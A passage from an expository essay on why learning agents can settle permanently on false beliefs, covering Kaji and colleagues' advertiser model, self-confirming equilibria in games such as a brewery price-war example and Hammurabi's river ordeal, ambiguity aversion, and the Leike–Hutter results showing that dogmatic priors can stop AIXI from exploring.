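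Complete learning has probability zero under the agent's prior on the set of α and β values where both conditions hold. For almost every true pair of values in that set, the agent ends with a wrong slope with probability 1. Kaji and colleagues also prove that, among rules that are smooth near certainty, a generic rule (in a technical sense from topology) never leads to complete learning, whichever normal prior the agent starts with.

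One might expect an agent that keeps adjusting x to keep learning. But for the advertiser, the gap D between its next choice and its past average approximately follows

next D ≈ (1 + noise/V) × D.

If D is small, the next observation contains little information about the slope, so b hardly moves, and neither does x. The multiplier averages about 1, but a gap that grows by 25% and then shrinks by 25% ends at 94% of its original size, so the gap tends to close over time. This tendency weakens as V grows, so it isn't obvious that it prevails. Most of the proof shows that the total variation in x stays finite.

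If an agent knows the theorem and its prior gives probability 1 to the values covered by the theorem's conditions, it is certain from the start that it will end with a wrong slope. It does not know in which direction it will be wrong, so it cannot correct for the error in advance.

Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 such advertisers with a true intercept and slope of 10. All had the same prior, centred on the true values, and differed only in the random noise they met. After 5,000 periods the slope estimates had practically stopped moving, and the beliefs lay very close to the curve

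a = 10 + 10b − b²,

which contains the Berk–Nash equilibria. On this curve, an advertiser that believes the slope is 9 also believes the intercept is 19. It chooses x = 9 and expects sales of 19 + 81 = 100, which is the true average of 10 + 90. Nothing surprises it. In the simulation, 56% of the advertisers ended up overconfident, meaning that they overrated their sales without advertising and underrated its effect. The other 44% ended up underconfident. An earlier model of overconfidence, by Paul Heidhues and colleagues in 2018, had assumed an agent that never questions its belief in its own ability. Here both types emerge from luck alone.

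The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, and a slope estimate of 9.999 counts as a failure just as 9 does. A separate result shows that large errors can also last. If an agent's prior is concentrated tightly enough near a wrong equilibrium of this kind, the agent stays nearby with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

### Targets, outside data and patience

The theorem does not cover some rules. A controller that chooses x to make the predicted outcome equal a fixed target y* uses h = (y* − a)/b. Then h_a = −1/b and h_b = −h/b, so h_b equals h × h_a and transversality fails. Kaji and colleagues study an agent that tries to keep y at 0 when the true intercept is 0 and the true slope is 1. If its prior is concentrated around the truth, it learns completely with probability close to 1, and it does not stay near the false belief that the slope is 2. Its adjustments also shrink, but slowly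 enough for V to keep growing. It learns because its choice of x does not respond to the undetectable changes in belief that make the advertiser's choices converge.

The setting is also narrow. The relation between x and y is linear and never changes, the noise is normal, and the agent's own choices are its only source of evidence. Kaji and colleagues acknowledge that outside data, competitors' actions, natural variation or compulsory experiments could change the conclusion. Computer scientists have built compulsory experiments into learning agents as forced exploration.

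The advertiser in the simulation ignores the value of learning, as do some automated bidding and pricing systems, which maximise the per-period objective their designers coded. A forward-looking agent would experiment on purpose, and its optimal rule may not be smooth, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026), extends the result to these agents. For every discount factor below 1, an optimal agent ends with a wrong slope for almost all true values in a similar set. In the advertising example, that set has probability 1 under any normal prior. A strategy with any chance of learning completely at such values is therefore not optimal.

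The reason is that experiments that sacrifice little payoff also reveal little. Moving x a small distance d away from the best-looking choice lowers the expected payoff by an amount proportional to d², but the information gained about the slope is also proportional to d². Once the agent is nearly certain, that information is worth too little to justify enough variation in x. McLennan's sellers differ because they choose between a few distinct theories, and a patient seller can still gain a lot by finding out which is true.

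Kaji and colleagues also simulated forward-looking advertisers with a discount factor of 0.6 and a true slope of 1. Those that began with a fairly firm estimate of 0.5 had a median estimate of 0.53 after 1,000 periods. Those that began at 1.5 had a median of 1.36.

Complete learning is compatible with optimal behaviour only if the agent is infinitely patient. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can experiment forever without lowering that average, provided that the experiments become rare or small enough. Its average regret per period then goes to zero.

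### Running too few experiments, and running none

These learners can all settle on a false belief without an extreme prior or a feared catastrophe. The seller begins at 50%, and the 2,000 short-sighted advertisers begin with exactly correct estimates. But they all gather some evidence about the alternatives, while the agent that fears a trap gathers none. Among sellers for whom the £10 price is good, 89% discover this at γ = 0.9 and more than 99.8% at γ = 0.999. No agent that faces a harmless B with p = 0.95 discovers that it is harmless, at any γ.

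The advertiser's forecasts are also most accurate where errors would most affect its profits. If it believes the slope is 9 when the truth is 10, its forecast is off by one unit of sales for each unit by which x differs from 9. Its expected profit is 59.5, and the maximum possible is 60. Nothing similar limits the loss for an agent that avoids B. It loses 0.3 per step if B would yield 0.9, and it would lose ten times as much if B's advantage over A were ten times as large.

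Infinite patience doesn't help this agent either. The patient advertiser can experiment so rarely that its long-run average doesn't fall, but using a real trap even once reduces this agent's long-run average from 0.6 to 0.

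## From 1993: false beliefs about how others would react

An agent can also be wrong about how other decision makers would react to something it never does. Game theorists study this using self-confirming equilibrium, in which every player acts in its own best interest given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Pierpaolo Battigalli introduced the concept in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium", and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced it independently in 1993 under its present name. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, finds the idea already in Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1937 that an equilibrium may exist only because some people have no chance of learning facts that would change their plans.

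The better-known Nash equilibrium is stricter than self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's strategy must be the best response to the strategies the others actually use, and a strategy is a full plan that covers even situations that never arise. Players in a Nash equilibrium therefore act as if they knew what would happen if they alone changed strategy. In a self-confirming equilibrium, they only have to be right about what they observe. Esponda and Pouzo note that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide if every player's model includes the truth and only one distribution of outcomes fits each player's data.

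### A rival that would not fight

Suppose a small brewery sells in one town and a large brewery sells everywhere else. The small brewery can stay local or expand. If it expands, the large brewery can tolerate it or start a price war, which would bankrupt the small brewery for good and leave the large one deep in debt. The table gives their average yearly profits in millions.

| Small brewery | Large brewery | Small brewery's profit | Large brewery's profit |
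|---|---|---|---|
| Stays local | (has nothing to decide) | 2 | 10 |
| Expands | Tolerates it | 5 | 7 |
| Expands | Starts a price war | 0 | 4 |

The large brewery would tolerate the expansion, because it would earn 7 by doing so and 4 by fighting. But the small brewery assigns a probability of 0.95 to a price war, so it expects only 0.25 from expanding and stays local. It would expand only if that probability were below 0.6. Every year it earns 2, as it expects, and the large brewery earns 10. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because a small brewery that knew its rival's plan would expand.

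Now suppose that the large brewery does plan to start a price war if the small one expands. The small brewery's belief is then correct, and the plan doesn't reduce the large brewery's profits because it never has to carry it out. The result is a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists often reject such equilibria because the threat isn't credible. They prefer subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan is the best one at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The only such outcome here is that the small brewery expands and the large one tolerates it.

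### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether players who start with private beliefs about each other will learn to predict each other. Their players repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs and always choose a best response to their beliefs. In the two-player case, the beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Kalai and Lehrer proved that players with such beliefs eventually predict future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The prediction result relies on the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins.

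The breweries can meet this condition. Suppose the small brewery thinks its rival's strategy is either "always fight", with probability 0.95, or "always tolerate", with probability 0.05. The rival's true strategy is "always tolerate", so the belief contains a grain of truth. But as long as the small brewery stays local, it correctly predicts everything it observes and, like the agent that only uses A, never revises the 0.95.

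The theorem guarantees only that the course of play matches that of a Nash equilibrium, so it can hold even when one player is very wrong about the other. The small brewery stays local forever, just as it would in the Nash equilibrium where the threat is real. In a two-player game, one can take a rival's actual plan and, in situations that never arise, replace it with the reaction the other player fears. This makes the false belief true without changing anything anyone observes. Convergence to Nash play is therefore no evidence that the players are right about each other.

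The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because each player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other's strategy. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games in which rational players, unsure of each other's payoffs, almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

### The river and the lightning

Patient players do experiment, so some false beliefs should not last. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) asked which false beliefs can survive. Their main example comes from the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi. Under its second law, an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he came out unhurt, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house.

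This law seems to rely on a superstition that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why anyone would need such an elaborate procedure. If people can believe this about the river, a ruler could instead tell them that lightning strikes criminals. That belief would deter crime just as well, without witnesses or judges.

In their game, a suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If he does, a witness can accuse him or falsely accuse someone else. Suppose that the river drowns 60% of people, guilty or not. Death has a payoff of −100, a crime is worth 20 to the criminal, and a false accusation is worth 10 to the witness. An honest witness dies whenever the criminal survives, so the expected payoff from honesty is −40. A lying witness runs the same risk but gains 10, for an expected payoff of −30. But a witness who believes that the innocent never drown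 expects −90 from lying. Witnesses therefore tell the truth, a crime has an expected value of 20 − 60 = −40, and nobody commits one. If witnesses knew the truth about the river, they would lie, and crime would be worth committing.

To see whether this can last, Fudenberg and Levine give each role a large population in which young players continually replace old ones. Players are matched at random, and each learns only from its own games. New players start with a prior that rules nothing out but can strongly favour the superstition. Fudenberg and Levine first let lifetimes grow without limit, then let the discount factor approach 1.

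The belief about lightning does not survive because it is only one step off the path of play, meaning that a single player can test it by making one unusual move. Patient young suspects commit a few crimes, notice that lightning strikes them no more often than anyone else, and keep committing crimes. More generally, Fudenberg and Levine had already shown in 1993 that patient players in this model can only settle into Nash equilibria. The belief about the river is two steps off the path, because someone has to commit a crime before a witness can lie about it. Young suspects still try crime, but they stop when they learn that it leaves them worse off. Witnesses then get few chances to testify, so they have little use for anything they might learn by lying.

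Suppose a witness is 90% sure of the superstition and otherwise thinks that the river affects everyone alike. A lie then has an expected value of −84, compared with −40 for the truth, so experimenting with a lie lowers the expected value by 44. Even if one lie settled the question, it would have only a 10% chance of revealing a gain of 10 on each later occasion. The witness therefore needs more than 44 later occasions, discounted to the present, to justify the lie.

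| How often the witness testifies | Discounted later occasions, γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | 99 | 999 | 9,999 |
| Once in 100 periods | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Once in 10,000 periods | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

At any fixed crime rate, a sufficiently patient witness would lie to find out what happens. But the crime rate falls as suspects' lifetimes grow, because they spend a smaller share of their lives trying out crime. In the model, lifetimes grow before patience does, so at every discount factor crime becomes rare enough to keep most witnesses from experimenting.

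The theorem shows only that such a superstition can last. It applies to games in which each player moves at most once per round, and its proof uses priors chosen to support the superstition. An outcome in which suspects commit crimes and witnesses lie is also stable.

Patience does not make the small brewery more willing to test its fear of a price war, because bankruptcy is permanent. As with action B, the threshold stays at 0.6. Fudenberg and Levine's result about beliefs one step off the path, which would otherwise cover this fear, doesn't apply because it depends on every player, even one who drowns, being able to play again.

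### Known odds and unknown odds

So far the players have treated uncertainty about their rivals like the uncertainty of a coin toss, but many people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3. Economists call uncertainty about the odds ambiguity, and the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

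Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, studied what happens when players in a self-confirming equilibrium are averse to ambiguity. In one of their examples, a player computes the expected payoff U of an action under each possible account of the opponents, and then values the action at

(average of U^(1/α))^α.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary expected value. Larger values of α give more weight to the unfavourable accounts.

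Suppose the small brewery is unsure whether large breweries always fight expansion or always tolerate it, and assigns probability p to their always fighting. Expanding is then worth 5(1 − p)^α, while staying local is worth 2 for any α.

| Ambiguity aversion α | Brewery stays local if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| Unlimited (judges by the worst case) | 0 |

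A much weaker suspicion can therefore keep an ambiguity-averse brewery stuck. Battigalli and colleagues prove more generally that greater ambiguity aversion can add self-confirming equilibria but never remove any. In their proof, a player who has used an action for a long time knows its average payoff, so ambiguity aversion doesn't change its value. The payoffs of untried actions remain ambiguous, so their value can only fall as ambiguity aversion increases. Alternatives that were unattractive before therefore stay unattractive. Bocconi University presents the result as a way to understand why policy makers are so conservative.

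Ambiguity aversion can also create outcomes that no ordinary Bayesian would settle on. In another example, players choose between two games of matching pennies against opponents who play heads and tails equally often. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a win and 1 for a loss, and the high-stakes game pays 4 or 0. An ordinary Bayesian always prefers the high-stakes game because, whatever it believes about the opponents, either heads or tails has an expected payoff of at least 2. A player with enough ambiguity aversion can stay with the low-stakes game, where it knows it earns 1.5 on average. This can happen only if players can't randomise, because tossing a coin in the high-stakes game guarantees an average of 2 against any opponents.

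The theorem also assumes that players observe their own payoffs. If they don't, even long experience with an action leaves them uncertain of its value, and the familiar action loses its advantage. Battigalli and colleagues show that if players observe their payoffs and learn the same amount about their opponents whichever action they take, every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, however averse to ambiguity the players are.

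Doubt can also grow without new evidence. *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (2025) extends the theory to players who begin to take seriously more extreme possibilities that are consistent with what they have seen.

### When players distrust all their models

An ambiguity-averse player still assumes that one of its models is correct. Formenti considers players who fear that all their models are wrong, which is called aversion to misspecification. For each model, such a player considers other ways the opponents might behave, with a penalty that grows with the distance from the model. The value of an action under that model is the lowest sum of expected payoff and penalty. The smaller the penalty, the more the player fears that its models are wrong.

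Formenti gives an example in which greater fear destroys an equilibrium. Action H pays 1 if the opponent plays L and 0 otherwise, while action T always pays 1/2. The opponents all play L, and the player has seen this, so H has paid 1 every time. The player nevertheless imagines that only a share s of opponents play L, with a penalty of λ(1 − s)². The value of H is the minimum over s of

s + λ(1 − s)².

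With λ = 1, the minimum is 0.75 and the player keeps using H. With λ = 0.25, the minimum falls to 0.25, at s = 0, and the player switches to T. The fear now affects the familiar action too, which does not happen with ambiguity aversion alone.

Two conditions together restore the rule that more aversion never removes an equilibrium. Players must observe their payoffs, and when they evaluate an action, they must rule out any alternative to a model if the alternative predicts different observations after that action. This is a heavy restriction, and Formenti acknowledges that such players behave as if they no longer feared misspecification at all. The rule holds for the small brewery without these conditions, because staying local gives it a payoff of 2 whatever the large brewery would do. Fear of bad models can therefore lower only the value of expanding. When the familiar action has a guaranteed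 payoff like this, distrust of every model makes lock-in easier.

### Mistakes, newcomers and missing witnesses

Real players sometimes do things by accident, and these mistakes eventually expose false beliefs if they bring play to every point of the game a positive fraction of the time. Fudenberg and Levine note that learning then leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the superstition about the river disappears.

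Mistakes that become rarer over time may not be enough to correct false beliefs. Suppose each player errs independently with probability 1/t in period t. The expected number of errors by one player is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so errors keep testing beliefs about play one step off the path. The expected number of periods in which two given players both err is only 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. Players may therefore never see enough evidence to revise a belief that only a double error can test.

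How quickly a false belief is corrected also depends on who sees the result. In some models of learning, the whole population sees each accidental test. If every small brewery thinks that all large breweries behave alike, one reckless brewery that expands and prospers is enough to refute their fear. If they think that large breweries differ, they need more cases. For example, a belief as strong as one based on 19 price wars in 20 expansions would fall below the threshold of 0.6 only after 12 peaceful expansions in a row. But if each brewery learns only from its own experience, the others learn nothing from the reckless brewery's success. Newcomers don't help either if they arrive with the old belief. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, some witnesses learn that they can gain by lying, but they eventually leave and their replacements start again from the prior.

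Players who die can't learn from what killed them, so Fudenberg and Levine treat each player as a family or gang that remembers what happened to its members. They add that the people with evidence against the river superstition are false accusers who were never punished, and they are alive to report it. This is typical of false alarms, because anyone who tries a harmless action survives and can report that it was harmless.

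When a belief is falsely reassuring, the people who could correct it may be dead. Suppose a mountain pass kills 30% of the travellers who try it, and those who die are never heard from again. A newcomer thinks the pass is equally likely to be safe or this dangerous, and then hears twenty travellers describe a safe crossing. If she treats them as a random sample, her probability that the pass is dangerous falls from 0.5 to 0.0008. If she remembers that only survivors can report, her probability stays at 0.5, because each report is equally likely either way. To learn the truth, she needs to know how many people set out. Unless a population counts its missing members, it may never discover a false reassurance that a lone agent would discover too late.

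Even a careful count works only if someone survives the harm to make it. If one person's mistake could kill everyone, the survivors' records would never contain a disaster, however dangerous the action was. If the action were in fact harmless, a mistake could still reveal that, because everyone would live to see that nothing had happened. But people who believe the action is catastrophic have every reason to prevent that mistake, and the better they succeed, the longer the false belief lasts.

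## 2000 to 2015: the universal agent AIXI and the prior that stops it exploring

The sellers, advertisers and breweries in economists' models consider only a few possibilities, or one narrow family of them. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an agent with a much broader prior that rules out no computable environment, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He expected it to learn to act optimally in practically any environment.

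### A Bayesian agent with a universal prior

AIXI combines two older ideas. Ray Solomonoff had shown that a universal mixture ξ, the weighted average of all computable environments, learns to predict any computable sequence. Decision theory identifies the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities of all outcomes. An agent in an unknown environment doesn't know these probabilities, so Hutter used ξ instead. AIXI is a policy that maximises V_ξ(π), the value the agent expects under ξ, which makes it a Bayes-optimal agent with a universal prior.

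If AIXI had only two steps to live, it would choose the first action a₁ that maximises

Σ over e₁ of [ max over a₂ of Σ over e₂ of (r₁ + r₂) × ξ(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂) ],

where e₁ and e₂ are the environment's responses to the two actions and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards they contain. The agent averages over what it might observe after a₁ and assumes that it will then choose the best second action in the light of that observation. A longer life adds more layers of the same kind.

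No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, because ξ is not computable, but programmers have built approximations. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

The weights in ξ favour environments with short programs. A program's length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, much as it depends on the programming language. Hutter wrote in 2000 that AIXI depends "slightly" on this choice, and counted it among the unimportant details.

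Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems in significantly fewer steps of interaction. This was his main claim, and he repeated it in 2007 in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He based it on an analogy with prediction, where Solomonoff's method has a strong guarantee against error.

Hutter knew that no agent can avoid every disaster. His paper contains a version of the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which the first action decides whether the reward is 1 forever (heaven) or 0 forever (hell). He proposed to count such a blunder as a single wrong decision, however much reward it forfeits later. He claimed that the share of AIXI's decisions that are wrong by this standard would fall to zero in every environment "of relevance".

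Hutter also identified the gap in his own argument. He could prove only that AIXI's forecasts become accurate for the actions it takes, but to choose correctly it also needs accurate forecasts for the actions it doesn't take. He called environments "uniform" if accuracy about the chosen action carries over to the alternatives, and he conceded that some relevant environments are not uniform. The A/B example is a simple non-uniform environment.

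### Good enough

Later work compared values instead of counting wrong decisions. V*_μ is the best value an agent can still reach in the true environment μ, given the history so far. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between V*_μ and the policy's own value goes to zero in every environment of some class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time goes to zero, which allows the agent to make bad mistakes forever as long as they become rare. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones.

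Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, disproved the conjecture by showing that AIXI can remain suboptimal, as can Bayesian agents with any other fixed prior. He published a further version in 2013 as *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*. The central step is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

Leike gives a short proof using an environment μ with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 0.5. "Explore" sends the agent down a corridor where every step gives a reward of 0, then back to the start. The corridor is longer the later the agent enters it. If the agent enters at step t, rewards after the corridor carry at most 1/t of the total weight in the agent's discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, the corridor is about 825 steps long at t = 4,000 and about 1,375 at t = 1,000,000.

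Suppose that AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. At each entry, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which shrinks towards zero. AIXI learns the value of the policy it follows, so its own estimate at these moments must also shrink towards zero. But μ is deterministic and assigns probability 1 to every observation AIXI makes, so the posterior probability of μ never drops below its prior weight w(μ). AIXI could always stay forever, which is worth 0.5 if μ is the true environment, so the value it expects from its best policy is never below 0.5 × w(μ). Its estimate therefore can't shrink towards zero, which means AIXI enters the corridor only finitely many times.

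If w(μ) is 0.001, for example, AIXI always expects at least 0.0005 from its own policy. Suppose that from some step after the 4,000th onward, its estimates of that policy's value are accurate to within 0.00025. If it entered the corridor after that step, it would have to expect less than 0.0005, so it never enters again. The proof doesn't establish when the last visit happens, because the theorem on learning one's own value has no rate of convergence.

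A second environment completes the refutation. It behaves exactly like μ until AIXI has made its last visit, and from then on "explore" gives a reward of 1 at every step. This environment is also computable, since its program only needs to include the time of the change. AIXI has the same history in both environments and takes the same actions. In the second, it therefore collects 0.5 at every late step when it could get 1. The average gap in the long run is also 0.5, so AIXI fails even the weak version of optimality.

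Orseau called this the "good enough effect". Like the seller who gives up on the £10 price, AIXI settles for what it has. It doesn't expect a catastrophe, because the corridor always leads back to the start. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume Bayesian agents handle the trade-off between exploring and earning in a principled way.

It is less clear that AIXI does anything wrong here. If μ is the true environment, each further visit to the corridor wastes hundreds of steps, and an agent that has made many visits has good reason to stop. Lattimore and Hutter designed an agent that forces itself to keep exploring, though this has a drawback. Orseau showed that a prior covering every computable environment is not enough by itself to make an agent learn everything it needs.

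His theorem also does not establish how much AIXI explores before it stops. Depending on its prior, AIXI might explore for centuries or hardly at all.

### A prior that punishes every departure

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI may never explore. Their theorem says that for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any number ε above 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ with the following property. If an agent has followed π so far, and V_ξ(π), the expected value of continuing with π, is greater than ε, then the agent's only optimal action under ξ′ is the one π prescribes. The policy can be as foolish as "always use A" or "walk in circles". Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because it can keep an agent following any such policy.

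The proof begins with an environment ν that contains a hell. As long as the agent has followed π, ν gives every observation and reward the same probability as ξ does. From the agent's first departure onwards, ν pays 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. For a history h, this means

- ν(h) = ξ(h) if every action in h is the one π prescribes;
- ν(h) = ξ(the part of h before the first departure) if h contains a departure and every response from that step on is 0;
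- ν(h) = 0 in all other cases.

The universal mixture can include ν even though ν copies ξ, which is not computable. The theorem uses the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, as closely as one likes, and ξ is in that class. So is ν, because π is computable and a program can therefore check whether the agent has departed from it. Leike later adapted the proof to classes that leave out ξ. In that version, every environment gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but punishes departures, and most of the prior weight goes to the twins.

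Next, mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The two coefficients needn't add up to 1, because only their ratio affects the agent's choices. Every environment with positive weight in ξ keeps at least ε/2 times that weight, so ξ′ is still a universal mixture. The true environment still has positive probability, and all the theorems on merging still apply.

Suppose the agent has followed π and has seen the history h. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of ν is

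½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = ½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε),

because ν(h) and ξ(h) are equal and cancel. The history does not appear in the result. The agent's belief in hell is 1/(1 + ε) at the start and remains there after any number of steps.

It remains to compare the agent's options. If it continues with π, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so the expected value is V_ξ(π). If it departs, it gets 0 under ν. Under ξ it can get at most 1, since no reward exceeds 1. A departure is therefore worth at most

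(1/(1 + ε)) × 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. Whenever V_ξ(π) is above ε, following π is strictly better than any departure. The agent takes the action π prescribes, its belief in ν doesn't change, and the same comparison applies at the next step.

| ε | Belief in hell, at every step | A departure is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
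| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.00100 |

With ε = 0.01, the agent begins about 99% sure that any departure from its policy leads to hell, and it is exactly as sure after a million steps. Even if it gives the remaining 1% of its belief to the possibility that departing brings the maximum reward forever, it values a departure at less than 0.01. It therefore keeps following its policy even if that policy is worth only 0.02.

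In the A/B example, the agent keeps choosing A if it assigns hell a probability above 1/3. The theorem needs a much stronger belief only because it covers nearly every policy and every alternative.

The dogmatic agent makes the same forecasts as an observer who uses ξ and watches it, because the two parts of ξ′ agree about everything that can happen under π. If the agent departed from π once and received any response other than 0, this would refute ν and the agent would continue with ξ as its prior, but it calculates that this test is never worth making.

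Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If the policy π guesses every third bit correctly and all the others wrongly, AIXI with a prior dogmatic about π gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

The agent can infer from each reward whether its guess was right, and therefore what the bit was. If the sequence follows a computable rule, the agent learns to predict its own failures almost perfectly. Even so, it keeps making the wrong guess because it remains convinced that the opposite guess would eliminate every later reward.

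The result applies to any Bayesian agent, not only AIXI, if its set of environments includes ones with traps and the prior's weights can be chosen freely. A dogmatic prior can then make the agent keep pulling one arm of a slot machine, or keep repeating any loop of actions that yields some reward.

### When the threat loses its force

If π turns out badly and its expected value falls to ε or below, the theorem no longer applies and the agent may leave π. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the expected value of π has fallen to 0.005. If the agent thinks an alternative would be worth 0.9 without the threat of hell, it values the departure at 0.0089 and leaves. If it thinks the alternative would be worth 0.4, it values the departure at 0.0040 and stays. The choice depends on the value the agent expects from π, which approaches π's true value in the long run. The agent will therefore keep following a policy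 whose true value is well above ε, apart from periods of bad luck early on.

Extreme short-sightedness also helps in the prediction task. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the next reward as so hedonistic that "no threat of hell can deter it". When π is about to guess wrongly, the agent has learned to expect a reward close to 0 from following it, and it is indifferent to all later rewards. Because it retains a small belief in ξ, it expects slightly more from the opposite guess. It eventually makes that guess, gets a reward of 1 and discovers that there is no hell.

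The agent has to be very short-sighted for this. At a point where π will be wrong twice and then right, in a repeating pattern, it is worth

γ² / (1 + γ + γ²).

This is 0.33 for γ = 0.99, and it falls below 0.01 only if γ is below about 0.106. Being short-sighted doesn't help an agent that always uses A either, because A yields 0.6 at the next step.

The remaining exception concerns environments without traps. Hutter proved in 2005 that a Bayes-optimal agent becomes strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states if its horizon grows without limit. In a Markov decision process, the result of an action depends only on the current state and the action. The horizon is the number of steps that carry nearly all the weight in the agent's discounted sum. A longer horizon helps because exploring such a process from scratch, to a given accuracy, takes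 a fixed number of steps. If that number is 10,000, exploration uses half of a horizon of 20,000 steps but only 0.1% of a horizon of 10 million.

Leike stresses two conditions on this result. The agent's prior must cover only ergodic processes, so the agent must be certain from the start that no trap exists. The horizon must also grow, which it doesn't do with a constant discount factor. For γ = 0.99, the next 460 or so steps carry 99% of the weight, however long the agent has been running. A dogmatic prior can then keep the agent from exploring even without a trap. A stretch of 1,000 steps at reward 0 leaves only 0.004% of the weight for whatever comes after it, so it deters the agent almost as much as hell does.

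### Every policy is best by some standard

The theorem had consequences for the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter had defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure takes the value of a policy in each computable environment and averages these values with the weights of a universal mixture:

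intelligence of π = Σ w(ν) V_ν(π) = V_ξ(π).

AIXI maximises V_ξ(π) by definition, so it has the highest possible score as long as the agent and the measure use the same weights.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy π almost perfectly. Suppose γ = 0.99 and AIXI's value should be within 0.01 of π's. Rewards after step 459 carry less than 1% of the weight, so AIXI only needs to follow π for 459 steps. There are finitely many histories of that length, and V_ξ(π) is positive after each of them because ξ always leaves some probability for later rewards. Some ε is therefore smaller than all of these values, though it may have to be extremely small. The dogmatic prior for this ε makes AIXI follow π for all 459 steps, so their values differ by less than 0.01 in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

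If intelligence is measured with the weights of that same dogmatic prior, AIXI has the highest score by definition, and π scores within 0.01 of it. Every computable policy is therefore nearly the most intelligent under some universal mixture, and Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing. "Nearly the most intelligent" means close to the best attainable score, which may itself be low under such a prior.

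If π is one of the worst policies by the original measure, the same construction makes AIXI dogmatic about π and so gives it a score close to the minimum. AIXI can also score badly if the measure changes and AIXI stays the same. Suppose the measure gives 99% of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any policy that begins with a different action scores at least 0.99.

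Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This seemed to set AIXI apart regardless of the weights, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Leike and Hutter argue by contradiction. If a rival policy beat π in this sense, the two would have to differ somewhere, so there would be a history after which π takes one action and the rival takes another. We can then construct an environment that reproduces this history and gives a reward of 1 forever after π's action and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse than π in that environment, so it does not beat π. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", since every policy, including always using A and always using B, has some that reward it and punish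 its rivals.

Leike and Hutter concluded that no remaining optimality result for AIXI was both meaningful and independent of the choice of machine. AIXI's behavior depends on its prior, and they came to regard AIXI as a "relative" theory of intelligence.

The theorem shows that giving every computable environment a positive weight guarantees nothing about exploration. Any such guarantee would have to come from the particular weights, which Hutter had treated as a detail. The theorem doesn't show that AIXI would get stuck if its weights came from an ordinary programming language, and Leike and Hutter themselves consider the machines in their proofs unnatural. A defender of AIXI can object that nobody would build an agent with the prior used in the proofs.

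### Seven bits

Hutter had good reason to treat them as a detail, because they matter little in prediction. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so it depends on the machine that runs the program. But any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, just as a computer can run programs in a new language once it has an interpreter. The invariance theorem states that if the translator is c bits long, the complexity of every sequence on the first machine exceeds its complexity on the second by at most c.

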